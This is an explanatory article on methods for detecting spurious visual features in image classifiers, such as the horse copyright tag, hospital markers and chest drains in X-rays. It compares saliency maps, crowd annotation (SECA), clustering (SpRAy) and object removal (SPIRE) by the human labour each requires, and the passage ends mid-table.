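# Methods for detecting spurious visual correlations in image classifiers, and the human labour they need

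## What spurious features are and what it takes to find them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. But a classifier can be accurate even when it relies on something that tends to accompany the object, such as a background or a second object, instead of the object itself. Researchers call this a spurious feature, and some of their methods for finding such features take far more human work than others.

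In a well-documented case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier scored very well on its test pictures. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, a bit of copyright text in a corner. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". This behaviour is often called a "shortcut", or "Clever Hans" after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it.

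### How a classifier arrives at a label

The horse classifier was an older type of model, but most detection methods deal with neural networks. A neural network passes a picture's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, called neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

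The layer just before the class scores, the penultimate layer, matters a great deal for detection, because the step from there to a class score is simple arithmetic. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class $k$ for a picture $x$ as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects this neuron to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, $D$ is 2,048. Each product $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ is one neuron's contribution to the score, so a researcher can list the neurons that push a picture towards "hummingbird" and then try to work out what in the picture sets them off. An activation in this layer also goes by the name "neural feature".

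A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image that shows how much an explanation method attributes the prediction to each pixel. The horse classifier's map highlighted the corner with the tag. A segmentation mask marks the pixels that belong to one object or region, such as a horse. A soft mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A saliency map depends on the classifier being studied, while a hand-drawn mask does not.

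### Core, spurious and harmful

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. Its example of a spurious feature is fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". Neuhaus and colleagues also require that the classifier use the feature. A bird feeder that often appears with hummingbirds is only a correlated feature until a classifier treats it as a sign of "hummingbird", which makes it spurious. This condition is useful because many features correlate with a class, and a given classifier may use few of them.

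Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful when it triggers the class by itself, with the object absent, as when a classifier labels a picture of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird". They distinguish two ways this can happen. The classifier may extend the class to pictures that contain no such object, as with the empty feeder. Or two classes may share a feature that is more frequent in one of them, as "fireboat" and "fountain" share jets of water, and the classifier then mislabels pictures of the other class that contain the feature. People use context too, and a spurious feature may do little damage if it only makes the classifier slightly more confident about an object that is present, such as a real hummingbird at a feeder.

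None of these definitions can be applied by looking at pixels alone, because what belongs to the class depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting waterbirds from landbirds. The water behind the birds is spurious if the task is to sort them by their own characteristics, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the plumage is spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending time near water, from those that data collection introduces, such as the tag on the horses. The second kind is usually easier to judge spurious once someone has noticed it.

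### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines an attribute $a$ as correlated with a label $y$ when $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$ in the training data. A model trained on that data may or may not exploit the correlation, and *UNMASK* treats the attributes that a model relies on as a subset of those that correlate with the label.

Suppose a test set holds 500 cows and 500 camels, with most of the cows on grass and most of the camels on sand. Classifier A responds only to the animal and is right 90% of the time, whatever the ground. Classifier B responds only to the ground.

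| Pictures | Number | A labels correctly | B labels correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The correlation is strong, since 90% of the pictures with grass show a cow, against 50% of all pictures. It is the same for both classifiers because they classify the same data. Their accuracy is also the same, and only the two small rows distinguish them. Without those rows, every cow would stand on grass and every camel on sand, and B would reach 100% accuracy while A stayed at 90%. A developer who picked the more accurate model would then pick the wrong one.

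Real test sets often resemble this, because developers commonly split one collection of pictures into training and test sets, and both inherit its correlations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that accuracy on such a split overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere. The obvious remedy is to score each row of the table separately and report the worst result, which Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, call the worst-group error. This requires group labels, which means someone has to record whether the suspect feature is in each picture. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available.

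Even a large gap between rows is not quite proof. Cows on sand might also be smaller in the frame, or the labels on those pictures might be worse. A cleaner test uses a counterfactual image, a copy of a picture in which the researcher has changed one thing, and counts how often the label changes; that share is the prediction-change rate. The Ferrari with the pasted tag was a counterfactual image. Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran the opposite edit on a neural network that they had tuned on the same photographs, and cutting out the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. The dataset was the same, with the same correlation, and only one of the two models depended on it. (The network had learned from other pictures beforehand, which may be why.)

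### Two failures with chest X-rays

The same problem turned up early in medicine, where more is at stake. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from the same two systems and from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on their pooled test images and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

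The network's AUC on the pooled images was high in large part because the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. On images from a single hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

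To test whether the network exploited this, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two systems. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network relied on which hospital an image came from.

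Retellings overstate how certain it is which image features revealed the hospital. Delzer and Bender, for example, describe the pneumonia model as basing its predictions on hospital-specific markers. Technicians do place a metal token in the corner of the field of view, and its appearance often differs by site. But the heatmaps that highlighted the token came from a separate network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital and which did so correctly for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough for that network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corner with the token would probably have changed little.

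A second case involves detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible in the image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pneumothorax detector with an overall AUC of 0.87 scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Since 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors were already treating. The detector did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. A test at another hospital might not have exposed this, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs.

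The gap seems smaller in a newer model, though the evidence is weak. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of MedCLIP, a model that combines X-rays with medical text. They measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. For patients without pneumothorax, the drain labels came from another network. The researchers inspected five images by eye, and three labelled "no drain" had one.

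### Proposing, showing, judging

Finding a spurious feature involves three tasks: proposing a candidate, such as the drain, getting evidence that the model uses it, and judging that the model should not. Someone or something has to propose the candidate, but the judgement needs a person. In the pneumothorax case, a radiologist proposed the drain after reading through the detector's mistakes and noticing how many missed cases had none. The comparison of AUCs gave evidence that the model used the drain, though any gap between groups is imperfect evidence of use. The judgement rested on medical knowledge, because a drain is a consequence of the diagnosis and cannot be a sign of it in a patient who has yet to receive one. Zech and colleagues had much better evidence of use, from the engineered training sets, but their candidate was vaguer.

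Methods advertised as automatic often automate only one of these. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) goes further than most and finds spurious correlations without human annotation, by looking for features that a model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an "unbiased environment". Choosing that environment still requires judgement, and whether human knowledge can ever be removed entirely is disputed.

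Detection is distinct from mitigation, which means changing the data, the training or the finished model so that the classifier relies less on a spurious feature. Mitigation often requires detection first. Four of the five mitigation methods that Delzer and Bender compared needed group labels, which people can't write until they have found the feature.

### What a method costs and where it applies

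There are four kinds of human work, or annotation labour. People may have to propose candidate features, and Singla and Feizi point out that a model can fail because of a feature nobody thought to list. They may have to mark pixels by drawing masks around objects in thousands of pictures. They may have to judge features, typically by looking at a few example pictures and deciding whether the highlighted thing belongs to the class. They may also have to collect test images, such as cows on beaches or feeders without birds, and check what each one contains. Hours spent on different tasks aren't directly comparable because the tasks need different levels of expertise. Almost anyone can outline a cow, but a board-certified radiologist made the drain labels for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

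Their study also shows a trade-off between labour and coverage. Labelling every medically relevant subgroup in advance is slow and misses any subgroup left off the list. Reading through the model's errors is quicker but depends on someone noticing a pattern. Automatically clustering the test images by their activations takes even less labour. This worked for the drains, which were present in 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same procedure barely separated the subgroups that the researchers already knew to matter.

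Methods that save labour usually rely on assumptions that limit the features, models or datasets they can handle. Singla and Feizi expect their method to struggle with features that have no location in the picture, such as gender or race, and the hospital signature that pervades a whole X-ray looks like a similar problem. Some methods need a model's internal activations, which a company that sells access to a classifier may not provide. Others need an adversarially trained model, one trained to withstand small hostile changes to its input, because its neurons are easier for people to interpret. Still others need a dataset with object masks, or one with enough exceptions to the correlation. For example, a method that compares cows on grass with cows on sand cannot work if the dataset has no cows on sand. According to the 2024 survey, authors seldom state such assumptions, which makes it hard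 to know what a method would have missed.

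## Reading saliency maps one by one, with a crowd and by clustering

A saliency map covers only one picture, so it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the same thing elsewhere. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) point out that finding out is demanding, because a person has to name the highlighted regions in each picture, reconcile the names across pictures, and then relate them to the classifier's behaviour as a whole.

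A person may also have to read many maps to find a spurious feature. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carried the copyright tag, so someone who opened ten of their maps at random would have about a 10% chance of never seeing it. If a feature is present in 1% of a class, a person would need to open about 300 maps for a 95% chance of including at least one picture that has it, and they might still not notice it. For this reason, Delzer and Bender warn that sensible-looking maps for some pictures don't show that a model is sound.

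### When people do not know what to look for

Many published successes with saliency maps come from researchers who already suspected a particular feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how the maps perform without such a suspicion. They trained classifiers on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

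To confirm that a model had picked up the planted feature, they added the feature to pictures that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then measured the fraction that moved to the target class. This is a prediction-change rate that counts only changes towards one class. They called models above 0.85 "spurious" and models below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature "normal".

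The researchers then examined three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, TCAV and influence functions. They used four versions of saliency maps. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

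Adebayo and colleagues measured how visually similar each saliency map was to an ideal map that marks only the planted feature. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four versions.

| Planted feature and model | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, model relies on it | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tag, model ignores it | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
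| Blur, model relies on it | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, and they barely showed the blur. On the dog pictures, plain gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the tag matters, and someone who trusts it will raise false alarms.

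All of this assumes that the pictures contain the planted feature. A person who doesn't know about the tag may be looking at maps of pictures without one, and would have to notice something odd in those. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps between spurious and normal models and concluded that they give no reliable warning. Their numbers are hard to interpret, because for three of the four map types the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ between the two models. But a person auditing a classifier usually has no normal model to compare it with, and can't tell which differences would matter.

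The user study is easier to interpret. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
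|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Saliency maps made people a little warier of the spurious model, but their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV requires somebody to have already thought of the concept and collected pictures of it, which can be a lot of work. For the bone-age task, a board-certified radiologist marked the relevant bone regions, with 325 pictures per concept.

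The participants were judging dog breeds, and a quarter of them had no familiarity with machine learning, so a radiologist reading maps of familiar X-rays might do better. The models had also been trained in the ordinary way, and Adebayo and colleagues cite evidence that gradients reflect a model's important features better after adversarial training. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict. It proposes another way to score explanation methods when the feature is unknown and concludes that some of them may be effective.

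### Paying a crowd to name what the maps highlight

Balayn and colleagues still use saliency maps, but they ask many people to each name what they see in a few maps, then combine the answers statistically. Their method, called SECA, has five steps.

1. Software computes SmoothGrad maps for a random sample of pictures.
2. Crowd workers draw a box around each recognisable thing in the highlighted areas and describe it with a type and attributes, such as "cross" and "blue".
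3. Software corrects the spelling and merges words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach".
4. The names become a table with one row per picture and one column per concept, where a 1 means that the concept appeared in a highlighted area.
5. Statistical tests look for concepts that go together with a predicted label.

The main measure in the last step is Cramér's V, which is 0 when a concept and a label are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. For example, if a classifier labels 100 pictures "shark" and 100 "lobster", and workers name "water" in the highlighted areas of 80 shark pictures and 20 lobster pictures, V is 0.6. SECA keeps only the concepts that pass a statistical significance test. It can also test combinations, such as a flashing light together with a stripe, and absences, such as a vehicle with no stripe.

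Balayn and colleagues tested SECA on models with known biases. They stamped dates on photographs of women and dates with times on photographs of men, then trained a gender classifier on them. "Hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a V of 0.93. In another test they tuned a classifier on pictures of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish that anglers like to be photographed with), whose backgrounds differ a great deal. SECA found water at 0.70, a human face at 0.65, grass at 0.58 and plates at 0.35. ACE, an automatic alternative that cuts pictures into segments and clusters them, returned mostly colours such as "white or beige", without showing whether the white came from a plate or something else. Adebayo and colleagues also had trouble with ACE, because its segmentation step isolated their hospital tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

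SECA can't correct a misleading map, and it relies on SmoothGrad, one of the methods that highlighted tags the model did not use. It also picks up objects that appear next to the important one. In one of the date-stamp tests, "coat" passed the significance test because coats appeared beside the text. Its V was only 0.19, and Balayn and colleagues suggest disregarding anything below 0.2, but an object that always appeared beside the important one would score much higher. The output is still a list of associations, so someone has to decide which are spurious, for example by recognising that a plate is not part of a lobster.

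### What the crowd costs

In the tests above, the researchers annotated the maps themselves, 300 per task. To measure how much of this work was necessary, they then used the results from 400 annotated pictures as a reference, drew smaller samples from another 400, and checked which concepts each sample recovered. A hundred pictures were enough to recover every concept with a V above 0.4. Two hundred recovered at least 90% of the concepts above 0.2, and 300 recovered nearly all of them. Results for weaker concepts remained unreliable even with 400.

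The level of detail in the annotations also matters. When annotators wrote only "lobster" or "background", the results were correct but of little use, because they could show that the background mattered but not which part of it. An intermediate level, with names such as "lobster claw", "blue water" and "food", was enough to judge whether a model behaved reasonably. The finest level separated the angler's face from the shirt, which helps someone who wants to rebalance the dataset. Finer distinctions between colours added nothing.

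Finally, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task contained ten pictures, took 28 minutes on average, and went to three workers. At that rate, 300 pictures take about 42 hours of paid work, and 100 take about 14. The workers found most of the expected background features in the fish task, including the water, the grass and the plates. But measured against the researchers' own annotations, the agreement was poor:

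| Level of detail | Share of the crowd's concepts that the researchers also found | Share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | 48% | 61% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 70% |
| Coarsest | 57% | 100% |

Balayn and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences in vocabulary. Where they had written "shellfish", workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp", and the automatic matching counted this as a miss. Some workers were more precise than the researchers and distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin. The explanation is plausible, and the automatic merging made odd mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with words about communication networks. But nobody checked how much better matching would narrow the gap. The experiments covered only tasks with two or three classes, and the researchers expect tasks with many more classes to need more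 pictures.

### Clustering the maps instead

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) instead reduces the reading by having software group similar maps, and a person then inspects the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in the same 2019 paper as the horse classifier.

It starts with a saliency map for every picture of interest, usually made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the class score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its share of the score, $R_j$, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

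$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the values assigned to the pixels add up to the class score. Shrinking the maps at this point makes the later steps faster and often more robust.

Next, the software compares the maps in pairs. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the similarity of two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

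$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate that $\sigma$ controls. The software keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours. It then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links, the graph Laplacian, to give each picture a short list of coordinates (this is the "spectral" part). Pictures with similar maps get similar coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can group them.

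The person looks at a few pictures and maps from each cluster. If one cluster consists of horse pictures whose maps have a bright patch over a corner tag, the spurious feature is easy to see, and the person can label every picture in that cluster "tag" in one step. SpRAy can therefore supply the group labels that many repair methods need. The person doesn't have to suggest the feature beforehand, but must recognise it and know enough about the subject to judge whether it is spurious.

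A common objection to SpRAy is that it groups maps by position, because its similarity formula compares them pixel by pixel. If one map highlights a tennis ball on the left and another highlights a ball on the right, the highlighted areas don't overlap, so the maps count as no more similar than maps that highlight unrelated things. The method therefore suits a tag that always appears in the same corner, but it may never form a cluster for an object whose position varies. Shrinking the maps helps only with small shifts. A more promising option is to use relevance scores from a deeper layer, where separate channels (sets of neurons that detect the same pattern across the picture) tend to respond to separate kinds of thing. Averaging each channel's scores over the whole picture would discard the position. Delzer and Bender also recommend deeper layers, because these layers can separate features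 that overlap in the picture, such as a texture and a colour cast.

### Testing SpRAy on five datasets

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers a known spurious feature. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one designated spurious feature. Four had 1,000 pictures for training and validation and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the feature matched the class in 98% of the pictures of both classes. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed like this, and the other was split evenly. The fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope pictures with a weaker natural correlation.

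SpRAy was nearly always right about the large groups in the skewed classes, which is easy when 98% of a class looks the same. The small groups, the exceptions to the correlation, are harder. The table gives the share of pictures SpRAy assigned to a small group that belonged there.

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious feature | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% | 100% |
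| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | No usable labels |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without cancer | Hospital's colour cast | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other | 82% |
| Follicles | Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% (as collected) | – |

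Only the artificial Squares pictures gave consistently good labels. Of the 30 non-smiling faces that SpRAy put in the "bold watermark" group, only six belonged there. This is surprising, since SpRAy's original success was finding a copyright tag, but this test was harder because every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. None of the five datasets has a small spurious object that appears in different places, so the study does not test the objection about position.

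On CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they needed labels for the designated feature. The black bar might be a useful discovery for someone looking for unknown spurious features, though they did not test whether the models depended on it.

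SpRAy also took far more human effort than the description of its steps suggests. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the pictures as points on a plane and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They had to try different network layers, plotting methods and settings, and the best layer varied by dataset. They couldn't pick the settings by looking at the heatmaps, because clear heatmaps sometimes gave worse clusters than unclear ones. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difficulty with single maps.

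### True labels against SpRAy's labels

Whether SpRAy's labels are good enough depends on their use. Delzer and Bender tested four repair methods with the true group labels and with SpRAy's labels. DFR retrains the last layer on equally sized groups, Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC make the model less sensitive to the activation direction that corresponds to the spurious feature. The table shows the mean of the four groups' accuracies, in percent, with results for true labels before the slash and for SpRAy's labels after it. It leaves out the four dataset versions for which SpRAy's labels were unusable.

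| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
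| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

SpRAy's labels gave a worse result in 14 of the 20 comparisons and a better one in five. On average, repair with true labels raised accuracy by 10.6 points and repair with SpRAy's labels by 7.8, so where SpRAy worked at all, its labels preserved about three quarters of the benefit. (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a repair method that needs no group labels, beat all four on most of the datasets.)

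Worse labels sometimes gave a better result, probably because some groups were very small. Outside Follicles, each small group had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The researchers chose the settings of each repair method by its average group accuracy on the validation pictures. A group of two pictures can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single picture shifts the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Many of the differences in the table are smaller than that. RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points on the symmetric Squares with labels that were almost identical to the true ones, which suggests that luck in choosing the settings played a large part.

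Small groups make detection harder as well. To form a cluster, SpRAy needs several pictures with a consistent pattern of relevance, and eight or ten varied faces may not share one. Delzer and Bender chose these sizes to mimic the scarcity of medical data. With hundreds of exceptions to the correlation, SpRAy might do considerably better.

### Grouping maps around a known attribute

A SpRAy cluster contains everything the model responds to, relevant or not, and a person has to separate the two. In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues proposed a way to separate them before clustering (*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*). The auditor must first name a suspect attribute, such as the patient's sex in a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs.

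The method compares three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the class are roughly unrelated, and a network trained to predict the attribute itself. For each picture, the software makes a saliency map from each network, divides it into a grid, and ranks the cells by relevance. Call the resulting lists of ranks $u$ for the audited network, $w$ for the reference and $v$ for the attribute network. The software removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear regression on $w$ can predict, and correlates the remainders:

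$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\right)$$

A high value means that the audited network and the attribute network focus on the same places more than the task explains. The cells' contributions to this correlation form a "shortcut map" of the picture, and swapping the roles of $v$ and $w$ gives a "task map". The software then uses both maps to sort the pictures into groups, eight in the main experiments. A picture can belong partly to several groups.

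On the chest X-rays, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the task maps concentrated on the lungs. For a hair-colour classifier, nine of the ten most typical pictures in one group showed men, eight showed blond people, and the classifier got nine wrong. Auditors can use groups like this to decide where to look. When Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used it to rank the other half, the 20% ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

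There is weaker evidence that the shortcut maps mark what the model uses. Covering the cells with the highest task contribution hurt accuracy more than covering random cells in nearly every case. Covering the cells with the highest shortcut contribution had smaller effects, and the gap between the best and worst groups shrank on the chest X-rays but grew on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. A cell can also enter a shortcut map because both networks gave it less relevance than expected, so a bright cell isn't always one they relied on. Because the groups depend on grid positions, the method, like SpRAy, has difficulty with features that change position between images.

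It also needs more supervision than SpRAy. Someone must name the attribute, label it in thousands of pictures, and find enough exceptions to the correlation to build a nearly balanced training set. These sets ranged from 4,742 pictures of skin lesions to 27,814 of lymph-node tissue. Ranking pictures by risk also requires test pictures with known classes. An auditor with all this could compare the groups' accuracies directly, and would already have a better classifier, the reference network. On the chest X-rays, the gap between the best and worst groups was 41 percentage points for the audited ResNet-50 and 12 for its reference.

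## Removing annotated objects and counting changed predictions: SPIRE

A saliency map can highlight an object that the classifier ignores, so a more direct test is to remove the object and see whether the prediction changes. Doing this by hand is slow, but if people have already outlined the objects in a dataset, software can remove any of them from thousands of pictures. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) uses this to search for spurious features, in a method called SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and Repair).

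The researchers tested SPIRE on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which crowd workers outlined objects from 80 categories, such as people, ties and tennis rackets. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. It gives a separate yes or no for each category, because a COCO picture usually contains several objects. A prediction counts as changed when one of these answers flips, for example from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket".

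### The search, step by step

SPIRE examines objects in pairs. Plumb and colleagues call the object that the classifier should recognise Main and the object it might rely on Spurious, although nobody has yet judged it spurious. Each picture falls into one of four splits: Both, Just Main, Just Spurious or Neither.

1. For one pair, the software collects the training pictures in Both.
2. It covers the second object with a grey rectangle, leaving the pixels of the main object visible. The edited copy now belongs in Just Main.
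3. It runs the classifier on the original and the copy, and counts how often the answer for the main object differs.
4. It repeats this for all pairs and sorts them by the result.
5. A person reads the top of the list and decides which patterns are spurious.

The pair's prediction-change rate is the share of pictures for which the classifier's prediction changes in step 3. SPIRE could also have pasted the second object into pictures from Just Main, but Plumb and colleagues found that removing objects tends to look more natural. Just Main can also be very small. For example, COCO has only 34 pictures of a tennis racket without a person.

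Before SPIRE, *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) tested classifiers by removing objects from COCO images. For each object in an image, it compared a copy without the object to copies that kept it but lacked one of the other objects. In 34% of cases, an older classifier scored the object higher in the copy without it than in at least one copy that still contained it. This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on context, but the percentage doesn't identify which other objects were responsible. SPIRE gives each pair of objects its own number, which a person can check.

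### Tennis rackets and people

When Plumb and colleagues hid the people in pictures of tennis rackets, the classifier's prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. They judged the classifier's reliance on people spurious because the rackets were still in the pictures.

They then checked it on ordinary, unedited photographs:

| Split | Racket | Person | Accuracy for "tennis racket" |
|---|---|---|---|
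| Both | Yes | Yes | 86.6% |
| Just Main | Yes | No | 41.2% |
| Just Spurious | No | Yes | 99.5% |
| Neither | No | No | About 100% |

The recall gap is the difference between the first two rows, 45.4 percentage points. The 41.2% figure is imprecise because photographs of rackets without people are rare. Where a split was too small, Plumb and colleagues added pictures from Google Images until it had at least 30. With about 30 pictures, the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way, which still leaves a large gap.

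The hallucination gap, the difference between the last two rows, is only half a point. A person alone almost never makes this classifier predict a racket, so by this measure the feature does little harm. But pictures with people and no racket are so common that they account for roughly 40% of the classifier's errors.

A saliency map could have missed this. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier no longer detects the racket when the person is removed, and it still reports a racket when the racket is removed. The saliency map for that image highlights the racket and the court, so a user might wrongly conclude that the person doesn't matter.

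### 2,700 pairs, 29 patterns

The 80 categories form 6,320 ordered pairs. Plumb and colleagues tested the roughly 2,700 pairs that had at least 25 training pictures containing both objects. For 29 of the tested pairs, the prediction changed at least 40% of the time.

To see how these patterns relate to correlations in the data, they calculated a "bias" for each pair:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{P(\text{Spurious} \mid \text{Main}) - P(\text{Spurious})}{P(\text{Spurious})}$$

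People appear in 54% of all COCO pictures and in 99% of those with a tennis racket, so the bias is (0.99 − 0.54) / 0.54 = 0.83. The bias for toothbrushes and people is almost zero, because people also appear in 54% of the pictures with a toothbrush. The table shows some of the 29 patterns, with biases that Plumb and colleagues calculated from unrounded percentages.

| Main object | Second object | Second object in all pictures | Second object in pictures with the main object | Bias |
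|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% | −0.66 |
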